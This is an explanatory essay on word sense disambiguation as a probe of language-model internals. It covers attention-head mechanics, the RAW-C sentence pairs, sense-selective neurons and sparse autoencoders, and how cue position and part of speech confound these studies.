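# Word sense disambiguation as a test of language-model mechanisms: its strengths, its confounds, and the role of cue position and part of speech

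## Ambiguous words, attention heads and the terms needed

"She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb" differ in a single word, yet a reader takes the first "lamb" for meat and the second for an animal. Word sense disambiguation is the task of working out which sense a word has in a sentence. Computational linguists have long treated it as a practical problem, since a translation program that confuses the two senses can mistranslate the sentence. Some researchers now also use it to find out which internal parts of a language model use context to determine a word's meaning. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) does this with pairs like this one in Pythia, a family of English language models. In this pair, "lamb" is the target word, the ambiguous word being studied. "Marinated" and "friendly" are the disambiguating cues, or simply cues, which are the context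 words that settle the target's sense.

### Homonyms and polysemes

In *Word Meaning*, Rodd (2026) divides ambiguous words into two kinds by their history. Homonyms have unrelated meanings that share a form by accident, such as the bark of a tree and the bark of a dog. Polysemous words, or polysemes, have related senses that developed as people extended the word's use. "Run", for example, applies to athletes, rivers, paint and programs. "Lamb" is a regular polyseme because it follows a pattern found in other words. English also uses "chicken" and "rabbit" for both the animal and its meat, as Grindrod (2026) notes in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*.

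Dictionaries give homonyms separate entries and list the senses of a polyseme by number under one entry. For *RAW-C*, the collection of sentence pairs that the Pythia study draws on, Trott and Bergen (2021) looked up their words in Merriam-Webster and the Oxford English Dictionary. Both dictionaries list the animal and the meat under one entry for "lamb", and both give the flying bat and the wooden bat separate entries. They differ on whether "drill" (electric drill, grueling drill) has one entry or two. Lexicographers have no single test for separating homonyms from polysemes, because shared etymology and felt relatedness sometimes conflict. Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson (2000), in *The Advantages and Disadvantages of Semantic Ambiguity*, suggested that homonymy and polysemy may be best seen as the ends of a continuum.

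The distinction between related senses and unrelated meanings seems to affect how people process words, even though the boundary is blurred. Rodd and colleagues asked participants to decide as fast as they could whether a string of letters or sounds was a real word. People responded faster to words with many related senses than to words with few. Unrelated meanings slowed them down reliably when they heard the words, but the slowing was not statistically significant in print.

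Most common English words have several senses. The usual estimate, about 80%, comes from Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson (2002). Gilbert and Rodd (2022), in *Dominance Norms and Data for Spoken Ambiguous Words in British English*, cite that work for the statement that at least 80% of common words have more than one "dictionary entry". Trott and Bergen, citing a later paper from the same group, *Modelling the effects of semantic ambiguity in word recognition* (2004), report that about 7% of English wordforms are homonyms and as many as 84% are polysemes, so words like "lamb" are much more common than words like "bark". The two statements are consistent only if "entry" in the first includes numbered senses, because only the 7% have separate entries in the strict sense.

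The traditional disambiguation task requires a list of senses drawn up in advance, from which a classifier picks a label for the word in a given sentence. Somebody must therefore first decide whether two uses count as one sense or two, and Trott and Bergen describe considerable debate over how finely to divide senses. Research on mechanisms can instead examine whether the model's internal state for "lamb" differs between the two sentences, and whether that difference corresponds to the difference in meaning, without requiring the model to output a label.

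### From one embedding to two vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it stores a list of numbers learned in training, called the token embedding. "Lamb" starts from the same embedding in both sentences, so that embedding has to serve for both the meat and the animal.

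Grindrod illustrates such a compromise with the homonym "rock" in BERT, an older Google model. The embeddings closest to that of "rock" include those of "stone", "boulder" and "cliff", but also "pop" and "punk", as well as "metal", which could fit either sense. A transformer gives "rock" a single starting vector, just as it does "lamb", and any separation of the senses happens in later processing.

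That processing happens in a stack of layers. Within each layer, several attention heads run in parallel, and each adds information from other tokens to the vector for "lamb". A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately, and the result goes to the next layer, which repeats these steps with different learned weights. The running vector that all these components read from and add to is the residual stream. Its state at a given layer, once context has been mixed in, is a contextualized embedding. A model therefore has one vector per layer for "lamb" in a given sentence, and the vectors for the two uses of "lamb" may be nearly identical at one layer and far apart at another.

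Models such as Pythia process text from left to right because they are trained to predict the next token. A rule called the causal mask lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens. In "She liked the lamb that he marinated", the cue "marinated" comes after "lamb", so it cannot affect the vector for "lamb". In the original pair, "She", "liked" and "the" come before the cue, so their vectors are the same in both sentences at every layer, and any difference at "lamb" must have started at the cue.

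### What one attention head computes

An attention head, in the description of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), reads from the residual streams at positions up to the current one, gathers information from some of them and writes it into the current stream. Three learned matrices do the preparation. From the current vector of each token they produce a query, a key and a value, all of them shorter vectors. To update "lamb", the head compares the query of "lamb" with the key of every token that the mask allows:

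$$\alpha_{t \to s} = \operatorname{softmax}_{s}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad s \le t$$

Here $t$ is the position of "lamb", $s$ runs over the positions from "She" to "lamb", and $d$ is the number of coordinates in a query or key. The dot product $q_t \cdot k_s$ is large when the query and key point the same way. Dot products tend to grow with the number of coordinates, so dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps them in a moderate range. Softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each result and divides by the total to get positive shares. The share $\alpha_{t \to s}$ is the attention score from token $t$ to token $s$.

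The example below uses a made-up attention head, made-up numbers and the sentence "She liked the marinated lamb". Each word counts as one token.

| Token that "lamb" attends to | Scaled dot product (invented) | $e$ to that power | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| liked | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| the | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| marinated | 3 | 20.09 | 0.73 |
| lamb | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |

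The shares add up to 1, although the column is off by a hundredth because of rounding. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) includes this requirement for each row in its definition of an attention pattern. A larger share for one word therefore leaves less for the others. If the dot product for "the" rose to 3, the share for "marinated" would fall to about 0.45, even though nothing about "marinated" had changed.

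So far the head has only divided up its attention. What it adds to "lamb" depends on the values:

$$o_t = \Big(\sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t \to s}\, v_s\Big) W_O$$

The head averages the value vectors, weighting each by its attention score, and the output matrix $W_O$ converts the average back to the size of the residual stream. Interpretability researchers divide the head's work into two circuits. The query–key (QK) circuit determines which tokens the head attends to, and the output–value (OV) circuit determines what information it moves from them. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes the QK circuit in terms of pointers and addresses. The query holds a pointer, and the head attends to an earlier token whose key holds a matching address. The head then moves the payload in that token's value to the current token. The payload need not resemble the address.

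The invented head shows why the separation matters, because identical attention rows can have opposite effects. Suppose that one coordinate of the residual stream goes up for food and down for animals, and that the value and output matrices turn "marinated" into +2 on this coordinate, "friendly" into −2 and every other token into 0. With the scores in the table, the head adds 0.73 × 2, or 1.46, to this coordinate at "lamb" in the first sentence. If "friendly" gets the same score of 0.73 in the second sentence, the head subtracts 1.46 instead.

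Suppose the row stays the same and only the matrices that produce the values and the output change, so that every token produces the same number. The head still gives the cue 73% of its attention, but the weighted average is now that number whatever the weights. The head therefore adds the same amount to both occurrences of "lamb", which leaves the difference between them unchanged. A head with a high attention score may thus do the disambiguating or contribute nothing to it.

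Real heads are harder to read than this because they have no labelled food coordinate to inspect. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the QK circuit "already legible", because anyone can plot an attention pattern. It calls the OV circuit the opaque half, because a value is a dense vector and training does not require any of its coordinates to represent something a person could name. This difference probably explains much of the appeal of attention scores as a starting point, but the scores need careful interpretation because they don't show what the head transfers.

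The plot shows that "lamb" attends to "marinated", but not why. The head computes its keys from the residual stream, which at "marinated" can hold information about the word's meaning, its grammatical role and its place in the sentence. The query–key comparison reduces all of this to one number. The 3 in the table could come from a match with words about preparing food, with modifiers of nouns in general, or with whatever token comes directly before the current one.

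### Comparing vectors, training runs and interventions

To say how far apart the two lambs are, researchers usually compute the cosine distance between their contextualized embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine distance between two vectors depends only on their directions, not their lengths. It is 0 when they point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In the invented example, suppose the vector for "lamb" has two coordinates, the second of which is the food coordinate, and starts at (3, 0) in both sentences. The disambiguating head moves it to (3, 1.46) in one sentence and to (3, −1.46) in the other, which raises the cosine distance from 0 to about 0.38.

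A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. A series of checkpoints lets researchers see when a head began to attend to the cue and whether the model's representations of the two lambs moved apart at around the same time. A random seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices. Runs with different seeds start from different weights, so a head that does a job in one run may have no counterpart at the same address in another.

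The last two terms are ways of interfering with a model. Ablation means disabling or overwriting a component, for instance by setting some of a head's weights to zero, and measuring what the model loses. Activation patching means copying an internal vector from a run on one sentence into a run on another. A researcher might take the vector for "marinated" at some layer, substitute it for the vector for "friendly" in the second sentence, and check whether the model's predictions shift towards meat. Rivière and Trott distinguish methods that change a model's activations, the numbers it computes for the sentence at hand, from methods that change its learned weights and so affect every sentence it processes. Patching changes activations, while ablation can change either.

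With these tools we can ask fairly precisely which components of a model use the cue, and whether they respond to its meaning or to something that goes along with it. In the lamb sentences, "marinated" and "friendly" differ in meaning, but both come directly before the target noun and modify it. A head that always attends to the previous token would give each of them a high score, and on these two sentences its attention pattern could look just like that of a head that picks out the word that settles the sense.

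## What an ambiguous word lets a researcher isolate

"Lamb" has the same starting embedding in both sentences of the pair, so any later difference between its two vectors must come from the context. If a researcher compared "meat" with "animal" instead, the vectors would differ before any other word had contributed. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) therefore call ambiguous words a "natural experiment" in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*.

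"Context" includes more than the cue, however. One of their pairs is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", and they compare the vectors at "bank". Their three models process text from left to right, so the only context available at the first "bank" is "The", and at the second, "I need to go to the". "Go to the" may hint at the financial sense, but "river" and "money" come too late to affect either vector. The lamb pair is better designed because only one word differs and it comes before the target.

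A researcher who uses such pairs also knows where the relevant information starts. In a news article, the clue to "lamb" could be a headline, a restaurant's name or several words together. In the lamb pair it is "marinated" or "friendly", so each head's attention score from "lamb" to that word gives a first indication of whether the head might be involved. This score measures only the direct route. If other words stand between the cue and "lamb", one head can move information from the cue to an intervening token, and a head in a later layer can move it from there to "lamb" without "lamb" attending to the cue.

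Human ratings let researchers compare a model's distances with other people's judgements, not only with their own idea of where one sense ends. For RAW-C, people rated how related two uses of a word are, from 1 (totally unrelated) to 5 (same sense). The ratings apply to pairs of sentences, so they can't show which attention head separated the senses. They also exist only for the original sentences. Rivière and Trott rewrote many of these to test attention heads, and they suggest collecting new ratings for the rewritten versions.

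### Why copying is not enough

Some of the best-known work on attention heads used tasks that a model can solve by copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes two heads that work together on text of the form A B … A. One head copies information about each token into the token after it, so B carries a record that it followed A. When A appears again, the other head, called the induction head, attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token. To find induction heads, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) repeats a random sequence of tokens and averages each head's attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first. Random tokens form no meaningful text, so this average measures only the copying pattern.

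Rivière and Trott chose ambiguity partly because a model can't separate two senses of a word, such as "lamb", by tracking earlier sequences and copying from them. "She liked the marinated lamb" contains no earlier "lamb" to look up, and repeating "marinated" would not determine what "lamb" means.

Heads involved in copying can still affect the results of a task that rules out verbatim copying. An induction head relies on another head that attends from each token to the one before it, and that other head would score highly on "marinated" even with nothing to copy. Copying and meaning also overlap more than the argument suggests. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found "concept-level" induction heads that copy whole lexical units and do word-level translation. When they ablated the ordinary token-copying heads, the models paraphrased text they would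 otherwise have copied verbatim.

### Word form and word sense

A component that is active at "lamb" may respond to the word regardless of its sense. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how common this is among neurons, the individual coordinates of the vector inside a feed-forward network. Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model with more concepts to represent than neurons packs several into each neuron. A neuron that is active for both the lender and the riverside would count as polysemantic, but it may simply respond to the word "bank", which names both.

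To separate these possibilities, Ait Hou and Hwa compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (lender) | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| **Different word** | "bank" (lender) and "lender" | "bank" (lender) and "kettle" |

They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of text from the 1960s in which people have marked the sense of each word. For each pair of sentences, they computed the cosine similarity between the neurons' activations at the target word. Activations were more similar for two senses of one word than for synonyms, the opposite of what would happen if neurons mainly tracked meaning. This was true in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters and included three from the Pythia family.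 It was also true of the outputs of attention heads, so the problem is not confined to feed-forward neurons.

Their lexical contribution ratio expresses the size of the effect. With $S$ for average similarity:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{S_{\text{same word, different sense}} - S_{\text{different word, same sense}}}{S_{\text{same word, same sense}} - S_{\text{different word, different sense}}}$$

For LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 between two senses of one word and 0.076 between synonyms, so the numerator is 0.041. Ait Hou and Hwa report a ratio of 0.45, which implies a denominator of about 0.09.

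Suppose that sharing a word adds $f$ to the similarity and sharing a sense adds $m$. The ratio is then $(f - m)/(f + m)$, so 0 would mean that the two contribute equally and 1 would mean that sense adds nothing. With the figures above, $f$ is about 0.066 and $m$ about 0.025. A ratio of 0.45 therefore means that word form accounts for $f/(f + m)$, or about 73%, of the range, rather than 45%.

This calculation assumes that the two effects are additive. Ait Hou and Hwa found an interaction smaller than 0.04 in every model they checked and took this as support for the assumption. But an interaction close to 0.04 would not be small relative to a range of 0.09, so the 73% is a rough figure.

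In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. By the same arithmetic, the contribution of word form drops from about 87% to 65%. The ratio does much of its falling in the early layers, then stays between 0.42 and 0.46 for six middle layers.

Some of this is unavoidable, because the two senses share an embedding. Ait Hou and Hwa also computed the ratio on GPT-2's raw embeddings and got 0.71. The ratio rises by 0.02 in the first layer, then falls to 0.63 in the second. They take the first-layer rise as evidence that the model amplifies the effect, but it looks more like GPT-2 inherits the resemblance from the embedding and gradually reduces it.

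### Sense-selective and sense-blind neurons

Averages over thousands of neurons could hide a few that respond to sense, so Ait Hou and Hwa scored each neuron separately. They took the difference between its mean activations for the two senses and divided it by the spread of its activations. They called neurons that scored above 2 sense-selective, and those that scored below 0.5 sense-blind if they were also more active than the median. Fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons were sense-selective at any layer.

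They then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to identify the sense of a word from the activations of one group of neurons. Accuracy was 91.1% with sense-selective neurons, 68.9% with randomly chosen neurons and 41.9% with sense-blind neurons, the last of which is near chance for two senses. When the probes had to identify the word instead of its sense, accuracy was around 85% with all three groups.

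The 91.1% is less impressive than it looks, because Ait Hou and Hwa had picked those neurons for differing between the senses. In a fairer check, they used no sense labels and looked for neurons that respond reliably to one word and little to others. Of these, 67.3% were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective.

Even so, "sense-blind" may be too strong a term. On a second dataset, built from Wikipedia sentences with 20 ambiguous nouns, classifiers reached 83.6% accuracy with GPT-2's sense-blind neurons, 89.8% with its more selective ones and 88.3% with all of them. Part of the 83.6% may come from guessing the more common sense. But neurons that each respond only slightly differently to two senses can together carry a lot of information, so a component that responds weakly on its own may still contribute to disambiguation.

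The ablation experiment tested whether the model depends on these neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of 142 GPT-2 neurons per group with their average values and measured the change in perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well. Specificity is the absolute difference between the perplexity changes for the two senses. The results cover 53 words.

| Neurons ablated | Specificity | Change on sense-A sentences | Change on sense-B sentences |
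|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | 0.66 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | 2.52 | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | 0.24 | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Ait Hou and Hwa summarise this as a 6.6-fold advantage in specificity for sense-selective over sense-blind neurons, which is the average of 0.66 and 2.52, divided by 0.24. Nearly all of the advantage comes from sense B. Ablating the sense-A neurons raised perplexity on sense-A sentences by 0.55, but ablating random neurons lowered it by 0.64, so a change of that size is not remarkable. The sense-B result is much harder to attribute to chance. In a separate measurement, ablating sense-selective neurons reduced GPT-2's accuracy at predicting words that fit the right sense by 8 percentage points, from 73%, while ablating sense-blind neurons reduced it by less than 1 point.

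Sense-blind neurons may still be useful, since a model has to register that the word is "bank" before it can decide which sense applies. Ait Hou and Hwa agree that these neurons probably hold a representation from before disambiguation. They argue only that researchers should not count them as evidence of superposition, because they encode a word and not several compressed concepts. That seems right, and studies of disambiguation need similar caution, because a component can be very active at an ambiguous word without helping to separate its senses.

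Ait Hou and Hwa also propose removing the effect by deleting 20 of the main directions along which a word's activations differ from those of its synonyms. This lowered the ratio from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in Pythia-1B. However, their explanation is that the similarity between two senses of a word rose slightly while the similarity between synonyms fell, which would widen the gap between the two rather than narrow it. At least one of the reported changes must have the wrong sign, so the method needs checking before anyone relies on it.

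### Ambiguous words in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, hoping that each feature stands for one thing. If that worked perfectly, the animal and meat senses of a word would activate different features.

Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18–36% of the features active for an ambiguous word blended its two senses across GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. In GPT-2, a dictionary of 128,000 features did no better overall than one of 32,000.

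However, a feature can blend two senses of a word without encoding that word. Ait Hou and Hwa give the example of a GPT-2 feature that is active on 47.5% of all inputs and fails to separate the senses of 232 words, among them "foot", "church" and "dance". They say that it encodes lexical form. But a feature that responds to so many words can hardly encode any one of them, and it may track something unrelated to both form and sense. The 18–36% is better read as an upper limit on the share of features that respond to a particular word.

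*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test on 1,112 sentence pairs from Word-in-Context (WiC), a dataset in which the two sentences share a word, used with either the same meaning or different ones. The test checked whether the most active feature at that word was the same in both sentences. A good autoencoder should give the same feature for "space" in "open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth", and another for the space in which astronauts walk. Accuracy on GPT-2 rose with dictionary size and levelled off at about 64 times the width of the model's vectors, or roughly 49,000 features. This fits the lack of improvement between 32,000 and 128,000 features, although the two teams used different autoencoders.

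Minegishi and colleagues also trained autoencoders on separate parts of GPT-2's fourth layer. Of these parts, the attention output had the features that differed most often when a word's meanings differed, so the researchers conclude that attention helps to distinguish the senses. The same features did worse on a combined score that also measures whether features match when meanings match, because they changed too often when the sense stayed the same. As Minegishi and colleagues point out, an autoencoder with random features would do extremely well on the first measure alone. Attention output may vary with context whether or not the context changes a word's sense.

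### Marinated pork

The same doubt applies to individual attention heads. "Pork" always means meat, so "marinated" doesn't resolve any ambiguity in "She liked the marinated pork". But marinated pork is different from smoked pork, so combining the two words can still help a model predict the text. A head that moves information from modifiers to nouns would do so for both "pork" and "lamb", and would disambiguate "lamb" only as a side effect.

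A researcher can call a head specific to disambiguation only after showing that it behaves differently when the target word has only one sense. Rivière and Trott mention such a comparison, "marinated lamb" against "marinated pork", but leave it to future research. Their experiments can show that a head takes part in disambiguating nouns, but not that its response depends on the noun being ambiguous.

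Suppose the head attends to "marinated" as strongly from "pork" as from "lamb". The model might still need it to separate the two senses of "lamb", and ablating it might make their vectors almost identical. But "disambiguation head" would be a misleading name, because the head would combine modifiers with nouns in general. The distinction matters for predicting what else the model would lose without that head.

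A full control would change the cue for both targets. The researcher could compare "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" with "marinated pork" and "expensive pork", and test whether ablation brings the two instances of "lamb" closer together than the two instances of "pork". But "marinated" and "friendly" are further apart in meaning than "marinated" and "expensive", so the instances of "lamb" might separate more for that reason alone. "Friendly pork" would match the cues but makes little sense. Single-sense targets like "pork" are also scarce if around 80% of common words have several senses.

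Existing studies include parts of this control. Scott and colleagues compared their ambiguous words with ordinary words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model, the median distance was 0.546 for homonyms and 0.223 for reordered words, and homonyms were further apart at every layer. A change of position or grammatical role alone therefore does not explain the separation. But the reordered sentences share all their words, while the homonym sentences share very few. The comparison does not test whether a word with one sense would move just as far if its two sentences had as little in common.

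There is some reason to worry that a model will mistake a change of context for a change of sense. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, hid the target word from BERT and trained it to judge from the remaining words whether the hidden word had the same meaning in two sentences. On the WiC dataset, it did nearly as well as with the word visible. In one example, "breed" appears in "a new breed of entrepreneurs" and "The breed of tulip", and BERT correctly classified the meanings as different. It gave the same answer when "breed" was hidden and when "type" replaced it, but human judges said that "type" means the same thing in both sentences. This is one example from a model trained on the task, but a control like "pork" could expose this kind of mistake.

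Invented words may offer a cleaner comparison. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) merged pairs of dissimilar words into artificial homonyms, such as "structalade" from "structure" and "marmalade", and trained small models from scratch on the altered text. In one version they replaced only half of the original words' occurrences, so a single model learned both the ambiguous "structalade" and the original "marmalade", which could serve as a control.

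Regneri and colleagues found that the artificial homonyms shifted towards the intended sense in the middle layers. But they measured the vector at the end of test sentences of the form "This is another structalade, like the other marmalade", so it could have moved towards marmalade by picking up information from the word "marmalade", even if nothing had changed at "structalade". They saw no such shift when the two merged words had similar meanings, as in "papango" from "mango" and "papaya", but they acknowledge that the similarity may have made any shift hard to detect.

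Their analysis concerns whole layers. To apply it to individual attention heads, a researcher would place "structalade" and "marmalade" in the same sentence frame, after the same cue, and compare each head's attention from the two words. These words would be more closely matched than "lamb" and "pork", because the researcher decides which word is ambiguous and controls how often it appears in the training data.

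## Choosing the words and building the sentences

A researcher who uses real words, rather than invented ones such as "structalade", controls only the sentences around them, so what an experiment can show depends heavily on how those sentences are written. RAW-C is a useful example because its sentences match each other unusually closely but still leave several explanations open.

### Four sentences, six pairs

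Trott and Bergen took their words from earlier psycholinguistic experiments on homonyms and polysemes. For each word they wrote four sentences, two for each of two senses, and kept the wording as constant as they could. The four sentences for "bat" are "He saw a fruit bat", "He saw a furry bat", "He saw a wooden bat" and "He saw a baseball bat". Any two of them make a pair, which gives six pairs:

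| Cues in the pair | Sense of "bat" |
|---|---|
| fruit, furry | same (the animal) |
| wooden, baseball | same (the club) |
| fruit, wooden | different |
| fruit, baseball | different |
| furry, wooden | different |
| furry, baseball | different |

The same-sense pairs are a control. Changing "fruit" to "furry" also changes the context, so the vector for "bat" will move a little even though the bat is still an animal. A model that separates the senses should move it further when "fruit" becomes "wooden". We need the same-sense pairs to estimate how much of that movement any new modifier would have caused.

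Trott and Bergen started with 115 words and dropped three because neither dictionary separated the two uses, as with "best-selling novel" and "thick novel". The remaining 84 nouns and 28 verbs gave 672 sentence pairs. Each target word keeps the same part of speech and inflection in all four of its sentences. For 13 words, at least one sentence needs "an" where the others have "a". Pairs with different articles diverge one token before the cue, though the article shows only whether the next word starts with a vowel sound.

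The ratings come from 77 people recruited through an undergraduate pool at the University of California, San Diego. Each participant rated one pair for every word, so each pair received about 13 ratings. Trott and Bergen coded the answers from 0 to 4, while Rivière and Trott use 1 to 5, but this difference doesn't affect any correlation. On the 0–4 scale, same-sense pairs averaged 3.46 and different-sense pairs 1.31. The median for different-sense pairs was 0 for homonyms but 2 for polysemes, so people regarded the two senses of a word like "lamb" as partly related.

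To measure agreement, Trott and Bergen compared each participant's ratings with the average of everyone else's, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the items in the same order. The mean was 0.79, and individual participants ranged from 0.55 to 0.88. That is good agreement for a judgement of this kind, but some of it comes from the third of the pairs that share a sense. Anyone who puts those pairs at the top of the scale will already agree fairly well with the other participants. The correlation is weaker evidence that people agree on how far apart the two senses of "lamb" are.

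Trott and Bergen list RAW-C's artificial sentences as one of its limitations, and using such sentences may affect results. BERT and ELMo, an older language model, barely distinguished RAW-C's homonyms from its polysemes. Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020) had found that BERT could distinguish the two, but they used natural sentences from SemCor. Trott and Bergen suggest that one possible reason for the discrepancy is RAW-C's tighter control over its sentences, in which a single word usually provides all the information about the sense.

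### Why the cue must come before the target

BERT and ELMo use the words on both sides of the target, so the cue's position did not matter for Trott and Bergen's study. In their verb sentences, the cue comes after the target, as in "broke the promise", and Pythia's causal mask prevents the target's representation from using it. Rivière and Trott therefore kept only the 504 noun pairs, 318 with polysemes and 186 with homonyms.

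The reason is a general property of left-to-right models. Take two sentences $x$ and $y$ and a target at position $t$, and let $h^{(\ell)}_t$ be the vector at that position after layer $\ell$. Then

$$x_s = y_s \ \text{ for all } s \le t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h^{(\ell)}_t(x) = h^{(\ell)}_t(y) \ \text{ for every layer } \ell .$$

The proof goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, the vectors up to position $t$ are equal because the tokens are equal. If the vectors are equal after some layer, then every attention head in the next layer computes the same queries, keys and values at those positions. The causal mask excludes later positions, so each head's outputs are also equal. The feed-forward network processes each vector separately, so its outputs are equal too.

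"I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" share their first six words. In any left-to-right model, the vector for "bank" is therefore the same in both sentences at every layer, and the cosine distance is 0 apart from rounding error. The attention scores from "bank" are also the same. The sentences first differ at "money" and "fishing", but comparing vectors there means comparing two different words. A researcher could add a shared word at the end, such as "yesterday", and compare its vectors. That would show whether the model represents the difference between the two trips, but not that it does so by choosing a sense of "bank".

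Scott and colleagues give this pair as an example of the sentences they built for activation patching. Copying the vector for "bank" from one sentence into the other would replace it with an identical vector and change nothing. Their full list avoids the problem for this word by using "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". The problem does occur in the sentences they used to measure distances. "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are identical up to "pen", and "They have a cast for acting" and "They have a cast for healing" are identical up to "cast". Both pairs remained in the data for all three models. The distance at the target must be zero in each pair, but a couple of zeros among roughly 160 homonym pairs can hardly change a median, and they would make the separation look smaller.

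Repeating a sentence lets a model use a cue that comes after the ambiguous word. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) give the model the whole sentence twice, with an instruction to rewrite it, and take the vectors from the second copy. Every word in that copy can draw on the entire first copy, including words that follow it in the sentence. To test this, they had GPT-4 write sentences with a shared opening and one of three endings: an original, a paraphrase of it, or one with a different meaning. They then averaged Mistral-7B's vectors over the opening alone. In a single reading, these averages are the same whatever the ending. In the second copy, the average for the original was typically closer to the one for the paraphrase than to the one for the sentence with a different meaning, so information from the endings must have reached the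 opening.

Repeating the sentence could make RAW-C's verbs usable. However, Springer and colleagues averaged across half a sentence, which doesn't establish that a single ambiguous word ends up with the right sense. Repetition also brings back the copying that ambiguous words were supposed to rule out, because an induction head at the second "bank" can use the earlier one. The method can help to show that a model is able to separate two senses, but it makes it harder to tell which heads do so when the text isn't repeated.

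### Where English puts its cues

Sentences taken from ordinary text would still link a cue's meaning to its position, because English tends to put the decisive words in particular places. Yarowsky (1993), in *One Sense Per Collocation*, measured this tendency in 380 million words of news, scientific abstracts, parliamentary debates and books. His program used only one neighbour of the ambiguous word at a time, such as the content word (a noun, verb, adjective or adverb) directly to its left. It chose whichever of two senses had occurred more often with that neighbour in a training sample. Always choosing the more common sense would have been right about 69% of the time.

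| Ambiguous word | Neighbour used | Correct, when the program had an answer | Cases with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | content word directly to the left | 99% | 33% |
| Noun | content word directly to the right | 98% | 25% |
| Verb | its object | 95% | 36% |
| Verb | its subject | 91% | 28% |
| Adjective | the noun it modifies | 98% | 54% |

The top row shows where the cue appears in RAW-C's noun sentences. In 56% of cases, the noun had no content word directly to its left, and in another 11%, the content word there did not appear in the program's training data. In the remaining cases, that word nearly always determined the sense.

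Verbs were less useful than adjacent modifiers for disambiguating nouns. Yarowsky's table gives 94% correct when the noun is the verb's subject and 90% when it is the object, although he writes that objects work better. The shares in those two rows do not add up to 100%, so he may have swapped some of the numbers, but verbs would still rank below adjacent modifiers.

The effect of distance depends on the target's part of speech. Yarowsky had the program choose a word's sense from a window of five words, then moved the window progressively farther from the target. The program could still disambiguate nouns reasonably accurately from remote context alone, presumably because a text tends to stay on one topic. Accuracy fell much more steeply for verbs and adjectives. Words like "of" and "the" were close to useless as cues when they were more than five words from the target.

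Adjacent words are also informative after very few examples. If a content word had appeared directly to the right of the target only once in training, the program chose the right sense more than 92% of the time using that word. Using a word that had appeared once 30 positions away, it did only 3% better than chance.

These statistics describe text, not language models, and they concern coarse distinctions between senses. Yarowsky's working definition counted two meanings as separate senses if other languages typically translate them with different words. French uses "agneau" for both the animal and the meat, so "lamb" might not have counted as ambiguous. Some of his ambiguous words were artificial, made by merging two words such as "guerilla" and "reptile", but he got similar results for every kind of ambiguity he tried.

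Even so, given these figures, a model might learn to disambiguate nouns without any head that searches for relevant meanings. A head that always attends to the previous token would pick up any modifier directly before a noun, and that modifier would usually be decisive. Later components could then use it to select the noun's sense. The overlap between position and meaning is therefore partly a property of English that a model can exploit.

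### What the noun sentences hold constant

RAW-C follows this tendency without exception in its 336 noun sentences, four for each of 84 nouns. The cue always comes directly before the target. Some cues are nouns, such as "fruit" and "baseball", and others are adjectives, such as "furry" and "wooden", but they all modify the target. These sentences therefore can't show whether a high attention score reflects the cue's meaning, its adjacency or its role as a modifier.

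More sentences of the same kind would make the average attention score more precise, but they would not help to choose between these explanations. The sentences are matched so closely that the properties needed to tell the explanations apart never vary. Rivière and Trott therefore had to write new sentences, some with a phrase between the cue and the target and others with a verb or a subject noun as the cue.

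### Words that the tokenizer splits

A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may split a target or a cue into several pieces. Rivière and Trott deal with this by averaging, both over the vectors of a split target and over the attention scores. Averaging the scores has a side effect that is easy to miss. Imagine a head that gives all its attention to the previous token. Its average score from target to cue would be:

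| | Cue is one token | Cue is two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Target is one token | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Target is two tokens | 0.50 | 0.25 |

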